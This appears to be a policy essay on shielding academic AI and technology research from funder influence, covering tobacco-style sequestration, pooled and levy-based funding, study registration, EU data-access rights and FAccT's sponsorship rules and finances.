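*Sequestration* means keeping researchers financially separate from an industry that has a stake in their findings. Tobacco is the usual model. *The Perniciousness of Tobacco Industry-Funded Research* (Dunnington, 2025) reports that the industry's Council for Tobacco Research paid for secret research under lawyers' direction and groomed potential expert witnesses. Several medical journals, including *PLOS Medicine* from 2010 and the *BMJ* from 2013, have refused to publish research with tobacco funding. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new foundation for research on ending smoking, and the deans of 17 North American public health schools pledged not to take the foundation's money. Universities can evidently refuse funding together, though they have to keep watching for industry money that comes through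 other organizations.

Sequestration stops a company from using grants to select researchers or reward them for proposals it likes. It doesn't change what researchers learned as students, and it can worsen their access to data. The evidence for sequestration is indirect. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely than others to link second-hand smoke to cancer, so leaving out their work should make the literature more accurate.

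A complete separation would be much harder in computing. Anyone can buy cigarettes to test, but only Meta can change the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook users. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 84% of the professors they could classify had some tie to a large technology company, counting old internships, so a strict rule would exclude most of the field. (Birhane and colleagues, who studied the AI industry's influence on regulators, also draw on tobacco, but for rules separating companies from government, according to University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.)

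It looks more practical for universities to refuse a company's money only for research on its own products, or on laws that would restrict or tax it. A chemist could then keep free Claude credits, and an economist could run Anthropic's trial of retraining. But Anthropic could not pay for a comparison of taxes on AI companies, though it deserves some credit for proposing one.

### Letting someone else choose

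A company can also pay for research without choosing who does it, as Amazon did in its 2019 fairness programme with NSF. This removes much of the risk of industrial selection, because applicants have to impress NSF's reviewers instead of Amazon's. But the company can still influence the theme. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, cited the programme in *Nature* that year when he objected that industry was shaping the science and laws of AI. A fund for "fairness in AI" is meant for work that makes systems fairer, so a proposal arguing that nobody should build them is a less obvious fit.

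*Pooled funds* mix several donors' money so that no donor can attach its share to a project. The most encouraging example is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car makers set up in 1980 to study air pollution, agreeing to split its costs. When industry groups disputed two large studies linking fine particles to early death, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the findings, which supported stricter pollution rules, even though half the institute's core money came from companies that might have preferred a different result.

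Voluntary donors can still leave if they dislike the results. Italy dealt with this in 2005, when its drug regulator began paying for independent trials from a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional spending. Because the levy is compulsory, companies can't threaten to withdraw the money. But it depends on a legislature willing to pass it, and a public body protects researchers from companies but not from politicians. An American researcher who relied on NSF to choose social science projects in 2026 would have had little protection from companies or politicians.

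### Reviewing and registering studies

University ethics committees mainly protect the people researchers study. They have no general duty to ask why a company wants the research, and they may not review the company's part of it. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook changed which posts about 689,000 users saw, to test whether emotions spread online. Cornell University's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had used only the results.

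Stanford has tried a broader review. Before receiving certain AI grants, applicants must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. After the first round, 58% of those who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. The survey measured researchers' opinions, not whether the review prevented harm, but the review happens early enough to affect which studies researchers do.

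Registering a study's plans in advance makes it harder to keep testing until something looks favourable. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Registration became standard around 2000. Of the trials published before then, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Better standard treatment may explain part of the fall, because it leaves less room for a new drug to help, but the change is very large.

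Registration suits Anthropic's fund well, since Anthropic wants to fund randomised trials and economists already have a public registry for them. It would not protect researchers from changes they can't see, such as the temporary measures Meta took during the 2020 election studies. Nor does it help if a company funds only the questions it likes.

### Public computers and rights to data

Public compute reduces researchers' dependence on companies for processing power. The UK opened a supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips in Bristol in 2025, and NSF has led a pilot of a national AI research resource since January 2024. Companies donated some of the American pilot's computing time and models. Researchers who apply through the pilot don't have to please a particular donor, but the donors could decline to renew. Whittaker's objection, that public programmes can end up paying for company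 clouds, doesn't apply to machines that a university runs itself. However, running its own machines doesn't give a university access to the inside of a closed model or an Instagram feed.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving researchers access to company data. Its Digital Services Act entitles them to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to request data that isn't public by applying to a national regulator, not the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children's health. A platform can object that sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator rules on the objection.

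This right takes away much of a company's power to choose who studies it. It also gives academics a reason not to take the company's money, since a commercial tie could make them lose access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. That October, it had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access. The right to non-public data is still new, and researchers need time to apply, analyse the data and publish. They also have to know what data exists before they can ask for it. A law about large platforms would not obviously help an economist who wants to know how offices use Claude.

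### How FAccT governs itself

The FAccT conference has tried several of these safeguards under pressure from its members. Young and colleagues argued in 2022 that its rules were too weak, using a 2021 paper as their main example.

Pymetrics sold a program that employers used to screen job applicants. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the program, gave them access to its source code, and agreed with them on the questions the audit would cover. The researchers found that the program met the 80% rule for hiring tests. Their paper had eight authors, four of whom worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The lead academic author sat on the executive committee of the FAccT conference when it accepted the paper.

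The authors disclosed the arrangement in the published paper and said they had complete independence. But FAccT's reviewers didn't see authors' names, so they may not have known that the company had paid. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited", and disclosure in a paper is not much use to a job applicant who sees only the advertisement. Young and colleagues speculate that the team probably wouldn't have submitted the paper if the program had failed. Their objection to the audit's scope is stronger, because a program can meet the 80% rule and still reject people for bad reasons.

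They asked for three changes: a registry of funding across computing, many more advocates and activists at the FAccT conference, and more open argument in place of an apparent consensus. The registry would track money by laboratory and department, because universities often pool funds and students may not know who pays them. In 2022, FAccT had already begun asking authors for more detailed funding statements, including an optional one on the funder's role at each stage of the research.

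Sponsorship has separate rules. Barocas and Hildebrandt published the conference's accounts for 2022, which make the choice unusually clear.

| FAccT 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Income** | **$775,000** |
| Corporate sponsors | $260,000 |
| Foundations | $105,000 |
| Registration fees | $187,000 |
| One-off gift from the ACM, its parent society | $223,000 |
| **Costs** | **$786,500** |
| Venue, streaming, online platform, event staff, ACM fee | $336,500 |
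| Travel and accessibility grants, scholars' programme, community keynote | $270,000 |
| Catering and invited speakers | $180,000 |

Barocas and Hildebrandt warned that without any sponsors, registration fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of the essential costs. But the essential items they list add up to $336,500, not the $386,500 they give as the total, so the gap is about $150,000. The foundations' money would have reduced it to $44,500, even without companies or the one-off gift. FAccT could have covered the rest by raising fees by about a quarter, if attendance hadn't dropped. So FAccT could probably survive without corporate sponsors, but it would struggle to pay for travel grants and similar support, which cost about as much as those sponsors gave.

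The FAccT conference pools its sponsors' money and gives them no say over papers or speakers. Its steering committee can reject sponsors. In 2022 it turned down Google and Meta, though DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, gave $75,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that members would reject only companies with recent scandals. Eighteen of the 72 committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences.

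According to the 2023 review, every new sponsor went to a vote. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, however, sponsors are accepted by default, and members vote only if at least two of them object. With 72 members, the committee could reject a sponsor only if at least 37 voted. If 30 voted and all said no, the executive committee would decide. Sponsors that give $30,000 or more get the contact details of attendees who agree to share them, which could help with recruitment. FAccT gives its largest sponsors up to eight free registrations, while EAAMO, a smaller conference on similar subjects, reserves no places for sponsors.

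The review process has changed more than the principles. FAccT (2025) required authors submitting to the 2026 conference to confirm that their profiles listed their current affiliations, to help manage conflicts of interest. The conference received a record 985 papers, 21% more than the year before, and added a stage for revising them, according to FAccT (2026). Reviewers and authors are still anonymous to each other under FAccT's August 2026 rules. Anonymity protects unknown authors from prejudice, and up-to-date profiles help keep friends from reviewing each other, but reviewers can't learn from either that a company has paid for a test of its own product, which authors could disclose without naming anyone.

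FAccT members disagree about what to do next. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes an exercise in which six people at the 2025 conference wrote 33 statements about its future. Others then voted on the statements online and added more. In all, 128 people took part.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT should not have big corporate sponsors | 34% | 43% |
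| It should take only the minimum industry funding it needs | 38% | 28% |
| It should cut its reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% |

Attendees at the same conference's town hall had given a standing ovation to someone who raised concerns about corporate funding, but the vote suggests they were less united than the ovation implied. However, the voters were volunteers, equal in number to about 6.5% of the people in FAccT's main online channel, and someone with several devices could vote more than once. The gap between 34% and 43% is also small for a poll of this size. The last statement combines two ideas, so a member who wanted fewer sponsors but more travel grants would have had to disagree with it.

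Dudy and colleagues gave the results to FAccT's leaders, who had made no commitment to act on them. The exercise therefore gave members a better way to express their views but no power over sponsorship. (The paper's acknowledgements thank Google's research cloud for computing time, which shows how hard it is to study this subject from the outside.)

### Every funder has an agenda

Foundations are not a neutral alternative to company funding. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, established Luminate, the largest foundation sponsor of FAccT in 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that foundations often depend on technology fortunes and invest in technology companies. A conference that takes foundation money may also compete for it with the civil society groups that do much of the practical work. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, is putting a reported £10 billion into an Oxford institute that will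 work on health, AI and climate change, according to Times Higher Education's *Will billionaire tech donors move fast and fix things in research?*. Even Equitable Growth, which names its advisers, asks for research under the title "promoting competition and supporting workers", which isn't neutral. Military sponsors want useful weapons and communications, and NSF follows the priorities of the government of the day.

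Funders' agendas differ, and a university can use the differences. A department with five funders can risk annoying one of them, while a centre that gets 80% of its budget from Anthropic can't. Limiting any single company's share of a centre's budget would help more than looking for a donor with no interests.

The size of Anthropic's grants gives a university some bargaining power. An economist who wants $25,000 from OpenAI will probably sign the standard terms, but a university applying for $10 million has lawyers and can negotiate. It should insist on the right to publish without approval, allowing only a short delay to check for private data, and refuse the grant if Anthropic won't agree. It should also ask for outside reviewers to select the projects, public registration of every trial, and payment on a fixed schedule regardless of results. Anthropic has said it would work with partners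 that can run many small pilots, so an independent body could take a large grant and divide it among researchers the company would not have chosen.

On those terms, Anthropic's money is worth accepting for a trial of income support, because the public needs the results and other funders are unlikely to pay for such a trial soon. Research on whether to slow AI down or how to tax the companies that sell it needs money from another source.
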